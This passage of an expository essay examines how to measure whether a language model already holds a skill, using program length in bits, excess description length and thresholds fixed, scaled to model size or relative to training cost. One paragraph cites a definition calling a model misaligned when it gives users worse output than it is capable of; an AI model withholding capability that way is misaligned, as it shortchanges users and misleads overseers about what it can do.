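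The scripts alone take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, more than the 208 bits of a 13-parameter adapter or the 160 to 1,600 bits of the 10 to 100 parameters in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. But a program's length also accounts for choices that a parameter count misses. If an experimenter picks the best of 1,000 random seeds, or chooses which parameters to train, the program has to specify that choice.

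### How far a few thousand bits go

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three language models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. They used each model as it was at the end of its first stage of pretraining. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), translation from English to French, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules that a computer can check, such as writing only in lowercase. For each method, they varied settings such as the number of examples, then kept every program that no other program beat on both length and score. These programs form a curve of performance against length.

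On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. The shortest script takes 2,080 bits, so at most 2,278 bits of the program can carry information about mathematics. That equals about 285 characters of uncompressed text, too few to teach arithmetic and English. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, from 22.63 to 34.43.

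Higher scores took much longer programs. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes. The last six points took a program about 275 times as long as the one that produced the first forty or more. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores only with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits. Even these programs are tiny compared with the pretraining data, which is 32 terabytes for SmolLM3.

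Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training on a small set of examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. Measured in bits, LIMA's thousand examples and Morris and colleagues' 13 parameters are two ways of finding a short program, rather than the rival arguments for the same hypothesis they appear to be. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried a mixture, a program that stores a few examples along with numbers that reweight the updates from each batch, but it did not improve on the curve. They can't tell whether that is because the curve is already close to the best possible or because the mixture was a poor one.

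They then drew curves for Olmo3 7B at three stages of training. With random weights, the best scores they could reach were 1.1% on GSM8K (mathematics) and 26.6% on IFEval (instruction following). With pretrained weights, they reached 67.6% on GSM8K using 5 million bits and 68.5% on IFEval using 25 million. After *post-training*, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it reachable with few bits.

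The second half of that conclusion needs qualification. The post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included material for GSM8K and IFEval, which is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues added curves for translation and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The developers also trained their models in an intermediate stage between the two versions, which for SmolLM3 covered 3.2 trillion tokens, or 12.8 terabytes, so we can't attribute all of the change to post-training. A low cost after post-training also doesn't show whether the model already had the skill, because a model that has just learned a skill for the first time will also show it in response to a short prompt.

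The pretrained version of SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of 50 billion bits, roughly the space its 3 billion parameters occupy. A program that long could discard SmolLM3 and contain a different model of the same size, so reaching the score at that length is no evidence that SmolLM3 knows the mathematics.

### The dispute over superficial alignment

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point out that performance often keeps rising long after the first thousand examples (Raghavendra and colleagues, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*; Nathan Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). As Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe the argument, a model that already had the knowledge and abilities for a task should reach its best performance after very little fine-tuning. On many tasks models need more, so the critics conclude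 that the hypothesis is at best incomplete.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is too strong a reading of the word "knowledge". Their version of the hypothesis concerns a stated performance level δ, so it can be true at one δ and false at a higher one. Olmo3 32B achieves most of its GSM8K score with a few thousand bits, and even their longest programs did not raise it much above 78.4%. The final points may require far more information than anyone has supplied, but that would not cast doubt on where the first 72 points came from.

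The reply is sound, but it settles the argument by letting both sides be right at different values of δ, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute. At a δ of 55%, pretrained SmolLM3 can do school mathematics if b is large enough. At 80%, it can't do so with any program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found. The pretrained model reached only 58.4%, while the post-trained one reached 82.8%. A developer who cares about the 80% threshold has good reason to say that post-training added something.

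Lambert is closer to the hypothesis's supporters than the label of critic suggests. In his Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he calls the hypothesis wrong but still holds that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour already latent in the model. He compares a pretrained model to a Formula 1 car whose team keeps the chassis and engine all season and gains speed by improving everything else. One AI team raised a model's average score from 35 to 48 in its second round of post-training, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

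The essay objects to the word "superficial". A few thousand examples can change a model's style, but reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can produce long chains of reasoning and much higher scores on hard tests, which is more than a change of format. These results don't conflict when measured in bits, because a change can have a large effect on behaviour while requiring little information. The essay also discusses a dataset of 14.3 million mathematics instructions, on which performance kept improving through the end of the dataset, but argues that most of the gain came early. It concedes that the hardest part is telling when a skill is entirely new.

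A common unit also weakens one argument for the hypothesis. *BitDelta* (Liu et al., 2024) compressed the difference between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. At that rate, the difference for SmolLM3 would take about 3 billion bits. The entire mathematics training set compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that repeats the training is about a hundred times shorter.

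The list of permitted procedures also matters here. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen et al., 2025) counted knowledge as superficial only if retraining a model's output layer was enough to bring it out. Mathematical reasoning failed this test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plotted the same method on their curve for Olmo3 7B and found that its programs were neither short nor accurate. Other programs did much better with fewer bits, so the failure was due to the method.

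### Excess description length

A program's length includes all of its training data, even the parts from which nothing can be learned. If some labels are wrong, for example, the program still has to store them. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called *excess description length* (EDL) that removes this noise.

They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of training questions. Only Alice has the answers. Both know every detail of the training procedure in advance, including the learning rate and the random seed. Alice uses the model's predictions to encode the first answer and sends it to Bob, which takes log₂(1/p) bits if the model gave that answer probability p. Both then train their copies on that answer, which keeps the copies identical, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the second answer. This method is called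 *prequential coding*, from "predictive" and "sequential". Once Alice has sent all the answers, Bob can train an exact copy of her final model without receiving its parameters.

The cost of each answer is also the model's loss on it just before training on it. The total for n answers is therefore the sum of the losses in the first pass through the data:

$$\mathrm{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i)$$

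Here ℓ is the loss in bits, and θᵢ₋₁ stands for the parameters after the first i − 1 examples. MDL is short for minimum description length. Later passes add nothing, because Bob already has the answers. Some of the total is noise or difficulty that even the final model, θ*, cannot predict, and its average loss on new examples, L_test, measures how much. EDL subtracts that part:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \mathrm{MDL} - n \cdot L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*)$$

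The remainder is the label information that the model absorbed and can use on new cases. The table shows this calculation for three invented runs of eight examples each, with all losses in bits.

| Run | Loss on each example in turn | Total | 8 × final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the ability | 3.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Model without it | 3.0, 2.9, 2.7, 2.4, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.7 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 12.2 |
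| Random labels, four options | 2.0 every time | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |

The first two models start and end at the same loss, so comparing their losses before and after can't distinguish them. Their EDLs differ by a factor of four, and with b set to 5 bits, only the first had the ability.

In the third run Alice sends almost as many bits as in the second, but the model learns nothing useful. Each label takes 2 bits to send because the four answers are equally likely, and training on earlier labels doesn't help predict the next one. A model with enough capacity may memorize the labels in later passes, but that doesn't lower its loss on new questions. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL is zero for such labels, and report that it fell to nearly zero in experiments when they shuffled the labels. EDL can be negative if training makes a model worse on new cases. If memorizing raised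 the test loss in the third run to 2.5 bits, EDL would be 16 − 20 = −4.

EDL also fixes a flaw in counting labels, which is that an experimenter who already knows the right rule can elicit it with one question. If the learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, a "yes" that identifies the right one has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and counts as 10 bits, the same as ten labels that each halve the set.

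The measure grew out of research on *probing*, in which a small added model is trained to predict some property, such as the grammatical role of a word, from a network's internal states. Those states preserve everything about the input, so the property is nearly always present, and the useful question is how hard it is to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this difficulty as the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the internal states. Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Representations by the Complexity of Learning Low-Loss Predictors*, subtracted from that number the lowest loss that any model of the given kind could achieve, multiplied by the number of examples, n. Computing the result requires practically unlimited data and knowledge of the lowest loss. Donoway and colleagues instead subtract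 the test loss reached by training, which anyone can measure.

### What EDL depends on

Donoway and colleagues state that EDL is a property of a model, a dataset and a training algorithm together. Suppose someone trains the first model in the table at a lower learning rate, so that its losses run 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and extra passes then bring it to the same test loss of 0.5. The total is now 12.5 bits and EDL is 8.5, which is above the threshold of 5. By this definition the pretrained model no longer has the ability, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

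They consider this dependence a feature, because algorithms differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. That is fair for a study of training, where comparisons should hold the algorithm fixed, as they advise. But a definition of what a model knows would have to take the lowest EDL over some list of algorithms, among runs that reach δ. Without δ, the definition would select a run that learned nothing, since its EDL is zero. The list has to exclude algorithms that contain the answer, because EDL doesn't count the bits needed to describe the algorithm Alice and Bob agree on. If an algorithm loaded another model's weights after seeing the first label, anything the other model can do would have an EDL of only a few bits.

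EDL also leaves out the bits in the questions, since Bob has them from the start, though they can matter more than the labels. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, prompts with four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 13 on a test of common misconceptions, compared with no examples. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come from the questions and the format. A program would have to contain both, so its length includes bits that EDL doesn't count.

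Rare cases have little influence on EDL. Donoway and colleagues calculate that a rule which saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the inputs improves the average loss by πΔ bits. If a thief tampers with the camera in one vault scene out of 1,000, a reporter that saves 1 bit on each such scene by learning to recognize tampering improves its average loss by only 0.001 bits. Its EDL would depend almost entirely on the scenes without tampering, so the vault's owner would have to measure EDL on a set of scenes in which tampering is common.

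### How elicitation and teaching differ in bits

The EDL of a single run measures how much a model absorbed, but someone still has to decide how much is too much to count as elicitation. Donoway and colleagues suggest also looking at how EDL *per example* changes as the training set grows. When a model already has the ability, EDL per example falls from the start, because the model absorbs most from the first few examples and less from each further one. When it lacks the ability, EDL per example first rises.

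Their toy model of a skill made up of K separate concepts shows why. Suppose a model's loss on a concept drops by Δ bits once it has seen an example of that concept. If r = n/K is the number of training examples per concept, then on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{EDL}}{n} \approx \Delta \cdot \frac{1 - e^{-r} - r\,e^{-r}}{r}$$

With 100 concepts and Δ at 5 bits, EDL per example is 0.90 bits for a training set of 50 examples, 1.49 for 179 examples, and 0.96 for 500. When the training set is small, what the model learns about one concept seldom helps, because most test questions concern concepts that weren't in training. EDL per example peaks when the number of examples, n, is about 1.79 times the number of concepts, K. It then falls as new examples increasingly repeat old concepts.

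This can separate elicitation from teaching without choosing b, because it relies only on whether EDL per example rises or falls. But the measurement has to begin with small training sets, because with large ones EDL per example falls in both cases. Format can also make teaching look like elicitation. If a task requires every answer to begin with the same phrase, the model learns the phrase within a few examples, and EDL per example may drop at first even though the model has not learned the skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

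They preview experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple stories. The teaching and elicitation patterns held across these models and across arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most telling experiment, the researchers taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, before taking the measurement. A task that had shown the teaching pattern then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

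*Bits That Count* reports a gap of orders of magnitude between elicitation and teaching, and also reports that these patterns reliably distinguish the two. Its tasks also include reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. The multiplication experiment is the strongest support for using bits as the unit, because the count changed when the model's prior knowledge changed.

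So far, EDL applies only to training on labelled examples. Donoway and colleagues leave extending it to reinforcement learning for later work, although reinforcement learning is now the usual way to train models to reason.

### Upper bounds and free resources

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, because proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop and give an answer. Every measured length is therefore an upper bound. Finding a short enough program proves that a model knows something at a given b, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model doesn't know it, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has thought of.

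The bounds can be extremely loose. The best program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for Olmo3 7B with random weights scored 1.1% on GSM8K. A program that ignores the random weights and contains the fine-tuned model's weights would score 67.6%, and at 16 bits per parameter it would take about 110 billion bits. Their methods missed this program because they learn only from data for the task, and school mathematics problems alone are not enough to learn English from.

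For the same reason, they can't measure I(T_δ; θ), the information a model contains about a task. Measuring it would require knowing the length of the shortest program without the model, which is even harder to estimate than the length with it. They suggest that I(T_δ; θ) could help judge whether a company can safely publish a model's weights. If the weights contain little information about a dangerous task, publishing them doesn't make the task easier. But showing that the information is low would require showing that no short program brings out the ability, and upper bounds can't show that.

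The choice of programming language matters more in practice than in theory. Changing the language changes every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for all tasks, and theorists usually ignore such constants. That is reasonable for a length of a million bits but not for one of 4,358 bits, which could be halved by replacing a few dozen lines of code with one more library. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that someone could abuse their rule for leaving libraries out of the count by moving a whole program into a library, though they did not do this themselves. A threshold of a few thousand bits therefore has no meaning unless the language and the libraries are specified.

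The cost in bits also leaves out the search for the program. The 395,000 worked problems used to train an adapter for mathematics add nothing to the adapter's length. So, as with a count of parameters, a low cost doesn't mean that the vault's owner could find the program.

Running time is the last resource these definitions undercount, and the most troublesome. L-knowledge gives it too little weight to exclude a search through every possible encryption key, and task complexity gives it none, so an encrypted encyclopedia in a model's weights counts as known under both. Task complexity can also understate what a model knows. Given unlimited time, a short program can find an input that crashes a piece of software by trying all inputs in order. The task therefore has low complexity without any model, and by this definition a model that finds such inputs in minutes contains almost no information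 about the task, which would be a dangerous conclusion to rely on when deciding whether to publish its weights.

More computation can also shorten a program in ordinary cases. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) studies the compression of text written by language models and describes a trade-off between computation and compressed length. An adapter trained for a particular kind of text doubled the unmodified model's compression. Many fine-tuning sets now consist of model-written text, so the length of the program for the same data could vary by about a factor of two, depending on how much computation the coding uses and whether the adapter counts toward the length. Any threshold in bits would therefore need a limit on running time, which someone would also have to choose.

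### A curve instead of a threshold

Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled way to decide whether a 1,000-bit program that reaches 90% would make a skill superficial. Their theory caps b at the task's complexity without the model, but nobody can compute that complexity, and for school mathematics it could be anything up to the size of a whole language model. So they publish the full curve rather than choose a point on it.

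Some models can be compared by their curves without a threshold. If one model scores higher than another at every program length, more of the skill can be elicited from it whatever b and δ are. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the choice of b and δ. For example, one model might do better with a 5,000-bit prompt and the other with a million bits of training data, in which case there is no single answer to which model knows more mathematics.

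How much the choice of b matters also depends on the model. After post-training, the curves are nearly flat beyond 10,000 bits, so thresholds of 20,000 and 20 million bits lead to almost the same conclusion. Before post-training, at 100,000 bits, Olmo3 7B's score on mathematics is still far below its maximum, and it keeps improving until about 5 million bits. Thresholds within this fifty-fold range therefore lead to different conclusions about the pretrained model, which is the model the superficial alignment hypothesis is about.

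## A fixed threshold, or one that changes with model size

Suppose a developer decides that a model with 7 billion parameters knows whatever takes no more than 1,000 labelled examples to elicit, and then trains a model with 70 billion. A *fixed threshold* would stay at 1,000 examples, while a *size-scaled threshold* would change with the parameter count according to a stated rule. The choice affects most comparisons between generations of models, because elicitation usually takes fewer resources as models grow.

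### The case for one number

The people who would use a model's knowledge don't gain resources when the model grows. If the vault's owner replaces her predictor with one ten times as large, her staff can still label only perhaps 500 scenes before she has to approve a plan. If 500 labels are enough to get the truth about tampering out of the new predictor but not the old one, a definition meant for her should say that only the new one knows it. The same reasoning applies to someone who wants to misuse a published model. Donoway and colleagues want to know how much ability a small, finite amount of information can unlock. They reason that if a few good examples can unlock a broad ability, a lack of computing power may be the main remaining barrier.

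A fixed threshold also puts all models on one scale, including those of unknown size. Many developers don't publish parameter counts, though *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to estimate them from the models' capacity for facts. Even a published count can be ambiguous. One version of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 has 300 billion parameters but uses only 47 billion of them for each token, so a threshold proportional to size would be about six times as high if it were based on the total count rather than the count used per token.

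Finally, a fixed number leaves less room for adjusting the definition to get a wanted verdict. Most size-scaled thresholds fit the form

$$b(N) = b_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{a}$$

where N is the parameter count, b₀ is the threshold for a model of some reference size N₀, and a sets how fast the threshold changes with size. It grows in proportion to size if a is 1, shrinks in inverse proportion if a is −1, and stays fixed if a is 0. A developer who would like to report that fine-tuning taught a new model nothing can look for values of N₀ and a that give this result, and can probably find a plausible reason for them. With a fixed threshold there is only b₀ to choose, and last year's choice binds this year's models. This works only if the developer publishes the number before taking the measurements.

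However, a threshold can stay fixed across model sizes in only one unit at a time. The 6.3 × 10¹⁶ operations that train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.5 million tokens train a 70-billion-parameter model on only 150,000. Training the larger model on all 1.5 million tokens would take ten times as many operations. The argument from budgets favours fixing whichever resource the user is short of, which is labels for the vault's owner and computation for someone with plenty of data and one rented processor.

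### How much cheaper elicitation gets

The main objection to a fixed threshold is that it counts more as known each time models grow, and part of the increase may have nothing to do with knowledge. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, the 29 reasoning traces that worked well on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct brought small or negative gains in the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions. With the threshold b set at 29 traces, the largest model counts as able to reason and the other two don't. Yet the smaller models did learn to predict text better from the traces, as shown by their improved loss on held-out data.

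The number of trainable parameters can't explain why the 32-billion-parameter model and the smaller models differ after training on the same traces. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a rank-1 adapter for the large model with only 0.03% as many trainable parameters, or about 10 million, and it still brought substantial gains. Even the smallest of the three models has 150 times as many parameters available for training. The result doesn't rule out that the large model gets more out of each trace for some other reason.

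Morris and colleagues found a similar trend when they counted trained parameters. The table compares two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on six mathematics tests. The last column gives the share of the improvement from full fine-tuning that each adapter recovered.

| Model size | Trained parameters | Average score | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 16 | 37.1% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 63 | 39.9% | 47% |
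| 3 billion | 252 | 45.0% | 80% |
| 3 billion | 504 | 46.1% | 88% |
| 7 billion | 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 7 billion | 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 7 billion | 392 | 54.4% | 95% |

The smaller model needs 504 trained parameters to recover nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. The larger model, which is about 2.5 times the size, needs 196, or about 2.6 times fewer. If this relation continued, a model with a trillion parameters would need only one or two trained parameters. Two model sizes are far too few to establish a law, but Morris and colleagues also expect that a handful of trained parameters may be enough for many tasks at that scale. A fixed threshold of 200 trained parameters would then exclude very little at that scale.

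Part of the trend may be mechanical, because when all the weight matrices share the same trained parameters, each parameter adjusts more weights in a larger model. Size is also only one of several influences. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74% on school mathematics, while a Llama model of the same size reached 60%.

Aghajanyan and colleagues first measured the relation between model size and intrinsic dimension, using the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The large versions have roughly three times as many parameters.

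| Model | Task | Base version | Large version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Paraphrases | 1,608 | 1,037 | 36% |
| BERT | Matching questions | 8,030 | 1,200 | 85% |
| RoBERTa | Paraphrases | 896 | 207 | 77% |
| RoBERTa | Matching questions | 896 | 774 | 14% |

The reductions vary so much that no single rule could cancel them all. Cancelling the smallest would require setting a to around −0.1, and cancelling the largest would require about −1.7. Better pretraining can matter more than size. RoBERTa-Base is close to BERT-Base in size but needs only 896 trained numbers to match questions, fewer than BERT-Large. Aghajanyan and colleagues saw the same downward trend across a wider range of published models, though their pretraining differed. Training many sizes in the same way would have been a cleaner experiment, but the researchers couldn't afford it.

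The logistic curve from *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* fits models of different sizes, but models whose curves have the same shape can still need very different numbers of trained parameters. Suppose one model recovers half of its performance gap with 100 trained parameters and a larger one with 10, both within the paper's range. If both curves have a steepness of 0.64, 30 trained parameters recover 32% of the gap in the first model and 67% in the second. With b at 30 and δ at half the gap, only the larger model counts as having the ability.

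### Knowing more or learning faster

A fall in elicitation cost has two possible causes. Suppose a model lacks m bits of the information that a task requires and takes in s useful bits from each labelled example. Ignoring that s changes as training goes on, it needs

$$n = \frac{m}{s}$$

examples. A model that lacks 1,000 bits and takes in 2 per example needs 500. A larger model might need only 100 because it lacks just 200 bits, or because it lacks the same 1,000 bits but takes in 10 per example. It knows more only in the first case, but with a fixed threshold of 200 examples it counts as knowing in both.

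There is good evidence that larger models learn faster. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction given the preceding text. Larger models needed fewer passes through a 103-million-token collection of Wikipedia articles to memorize 90% of it, even when all the models had the same learning rate. Larger models also generally memorized more before they began to overfit.

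None of these models knew anything at the start, so prior knowledge can't explain the difference. But a model that learns English grammar sooner will also predict more tokens correctly, so the measure mixes memory for particular facts with general skill. In a side experiment that is harder to explain in terms of knowledge, Tirumala and colleagues gave a model more parameters but no more information by adding vocabulary tokens that never occurred in the training text. The model memorized the text faster.

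The advantage of larger models also depends on the target. All sizes needed about the same number of passes to memorize 40% of the Wikipedia text. Among models trained to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, larger models were slower to reach low targets and faster only for targets above 60% to 70%. This reversal disappeared on a much larger body of text. A rule that corrects for learning speed might therefore need a different exponent for each δ. Tirumala and colleagues did not establish why larger models memorize faster.

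More recently, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight entities and their properties, so that no model could have seen the facts before. They mixed sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely" into the continued pretraining data of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Larger Pythia models memorized the facts faster.

The entities also fell into categories with shared properties, so a model could infer that what held for one entity would probably hold for its closest relative. Sobotka and colleagues taught a model a property of one entity, then measured how much probability it gave that property for the relative, compared with properties of more distant entities. On this measure, larger models generalized less well from the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that a large model can store each fact separately, so it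 has less need to find the pattern. A larger model may therefore learn faster when the task is to memorize but slower when the task is to generalize.

Larger models also know more, especially about rare things. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorted memorized sequences into types. Rare sequences that a model can't easily reconstruct made up 4.49% of the sequences memorized by a model with 70 million parameters and 11.34% of those memorized by one with 12 billion.

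*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a smaller model would learn with more data from what it would never learn. In the paper's simplest setting, a model of width N has room for N features and ends up with those of highest *utility*. A feature's utility is the frequency of a task multiplied by how much the feature matters to that task.

Suppose 95% of the data comes from a common task that has five features with importances 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The other 5% comes from a rare task that has a single feature with importance 1. Multiplying each importance by the task's share of the data gives utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04 for the common features and 0.05 for the rare one. A model with room for four features learns only common ones, however long it trains, while a model with room for five also learns the rare one.

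In simulations of this setting, small models learned part of the rare task each time it appeared, but updates for common tasks overwrote it before the next appearance. Huang and colleagues also pretrained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on text that included new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. If tampering is rare in a vault predictor's training data, a large predictor may have learned to represent it while a small one did not. A lower elicitation cost in the large predictor would then reflect a real difference in knowledge.

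Parameter count may matter mainly because larger models predict text better. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tracked the same 300 facts through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. When the models with 70 million and 160 million parameters had equal loss on held-out text, the number of facts they had acquired typically differed by only about two. These models are tiny by current standards, but if the result holds for larger ones, a threshold that depends on loss would make more sense than one that depends on size.

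### Three scaling rules

A threshold that shrinks with model size is meant to offset larger models' faster learning. If a model takes in s bits per example, a threshold of b examples permits about b × s bits of teaching. When s doubles, halving b keeps that amount the same. The exponent relating the threshold to model size is hard to choose. The results of Morris and colleagues and of Aghajanyan and colleagues can't determine it, because they come from tasks that the models may partly know already. A rule that cancelled the whole trend with size would also cancel any real gain in knowledge.

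The reason for making the threshold grow in proportion to model size is that larger models store more, so the same amount of new information is a smaller change to them. Donoway and colleagues do something similar when they divide EDL by the number of trainable parameters to compare models of different sizes. A limit on this ratio is equivalent to a threshold proportional to model size under full fine-tuning, but to a fixed threshold if every model is trained with an adapter that has the same number of parameters. They use the ratio to check whether the trained parameters have room for what the model absorbs, not to define knowledge.

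The amount a model stores may not grow in proportion to its size. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites a finding that a tenfold increase in size raised memorization by only 19%. That figure may understate the growth in capacity, because a large model can't memorize more than its training data contains. But even if storage did grow in proportion to size, that would not justify raising the threshold in proportion. Picking out one of a billion stored facts takes about 30 bits, and one of ten billion takes about 33, so storing ten times as many facts is a reason to raise a threshold by about 3 bits.

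A constant threshold does not correct for learning speed or storage. It suits a user who cares only whether she has the resources to get the answer.

The three rules can lead to three different conclusions from the same measurements. Suppose it takes 800 labelled examples to elicit a skill from a 7-billion-parameter model and 400 to elicit it from a 70-billion-parameter one. Suppose also that the threshold for a 14-billion-parameter model is 1,000 examples under every rule.

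| Rule | Threshold at 7 billion | Does it know? | Threshold at 70 billion | Does it know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks in inverse proportion to size | 2,000 | Yes | 200 | No |
| Stays constant | 1,000 | Yes | 1,000 | Yes |
| Grows in proportion to size | 500 | No | 5,000 | Yes |

Switching from the first rule to the last reverses the verdict on each model, although neither model has changed. The verdicts also depend on the reference size. If the 1,000 examples had applied to a 7-billion-parameter model instead, that model would count as having the skill under all three rules.

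The shrinking rule gives the vault's owner the wrong result. She could elicit the truth from the large predictor with half as many labels as from the small one, yet only the small one would count as knowing it. At a trillion parameters, the threshold would fall to 14 examples. Even a model that has mastered a task may need several examples to learn what kind of answer the user wants, so as models grow, the rule would eventually exclude skills they plainly have. The growing rule is too permissive, because it allows the large model to train on up to 5,000 examples, which is enough to teach it a good deal.

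A threshold scaled to parameter count also cannot adjust for changes within a single model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that program length fell sharply after post-training, even though the number of parameters stayed the same.

### Comparing with a fact that is new to the model

Learning speed doesn't have to be guessed from size, because an experimenter can measure it. For each model, the experimenter measures the cost of the fact or skill in question and then the cost of an equally complex one that the model can't have met before. If the new one requires m₀ bits, all of which the model lacks, it takes n₀ = m₀/s examples. Dividing one cost by the other removes s:

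$$\frac{n}{n_0} = \frac{m}{m_0}$$

The result is the share of the required information that the model still lacks. Applied to the costs of 800 and 400 examples, the test could come out in either of these ways:

| | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for the skill | 800 | 400 |
| **If the larger model learns ten times faster** | | |
| Examples needed for a new skill | 8,000 | 800 |
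| Share of the skill still missing | 10% | 50% |
| **If both learn equally fast** | | |
| Examples needed for a new skill | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of the skill still missing | 10% | 5% |

The larger model may need fewer examples because it learns ten times faster, even though it knows much less of the skill, or because it knows more of the skill and both models learn equally fast. The original two costs are the same in both cases, so no threshold based only on those costs and the models' sizes can distinguish them. The shrinking rule sets thresholds of 2,000 and 200 examples. If learning speed grows in proportion to size, each threshold is a quarter of the cost of teaching that model a new skill. If the models learn equally fast, 200 examples is only 2.5% of that cost, and the rule wrongly classifies the larger model as lacking a skill that it has almost entirely.

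The test depends on finding a new fact or skill of equal complexity, which is fairly easy for facts. To test whether a model knows the spouses of 1,000 people, an experimenter can make up 1,000 other couples. These should pair ordinary names in new ways, because strings like "bisder" are probably harder to learn, and a control that is too hard makes the model seem to know the real facts better than it does. The answers are invented, so the control needs no human labelling, only more computation. For a skill, one option is to keep the same rule but scramble its symbols or labels.

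The control also has to test the same kind of success as the skill being measured. Sobotka and colleagues found that size helped with memorizing new facts but hurt generalization, so a control that tests only memory can't correct for learning speed on a skill that requires generalizing. The control should also start from the same version of the model, because in their experiments more pretraining on ordinary text generally improved generalization from new facts at the same model size.

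Comparing whole learning curves would be safer than comparing single costs, since the effect of model size on memorization can vary so much with the target. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) does this for facts in pretraining. It measures how accurately a model recalls facts as a function of how often they have appeared in its training data, rather than looking for the moment the model learns each fact. If a real fact takes a tenth as many examples as an invented one at every δ, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of δ.

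An experimenter could apply this test to the 29 reasoning traces without a scaling rule, by fine-tuning the three Qwen models on a few dozen examples of an equally hard kind of reasoning that is new to all of them. If the 32-billion-parameter model learned the new kind as quickly as it succeeded with the traces, that success would be evidence of fast learning. If it failed, as the smaller models did with the traces, it probably had most of the original skill already.

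## A threshold relative to the cost of training

A *relative threshold* is a share, such as 1%, of some other training cost, so nobody has to pick a number of examples or tokens. Researchers have used either the cost of all of pretraining or the cost of learning the same thing from scratch as the denominator. For a large model, the first can be thousands of times the second, so a 1% threshold can allow far more training when it is based on pretraining.

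### A share of pretraining

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* gives the plainest version in an appendix. It counts a model as capable of a task if someone can make the model perform it by "fine-tuning on a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training", but gives no figure for "much smaller". The appendix needs a notion of capability because it calls a model misaligned if the model gives users worse output than it is capable of giving. Fine-tuning is one of several sufficient conditions, alongside prompting, direct changes to the model's internals, and any other technique that brings out latent capabilities instead of adding new ones. That last condition assumes a distinction between latent and new capabilities, which a cost-based definition has to supply.

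A share of pretraining has real attractions. Developers know how much data they used, so the denominator costs nothing to measure. The share is also nearly the same in two units. With training computation at about 6ND operations, the parameter count N cancels if fine-tuning changes all the weights:

$$\frac{6ND_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{6ND_{\text{pretraining}}} = \frac{D_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{D_{\text{pretraining}}}$$

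Relative computation is then just relative tokens. (With a small adapter, the program skips the gradients for the frozen weights, which brings the six operations down to about four and the share of computation down to two-thirds of the share of tokens.)

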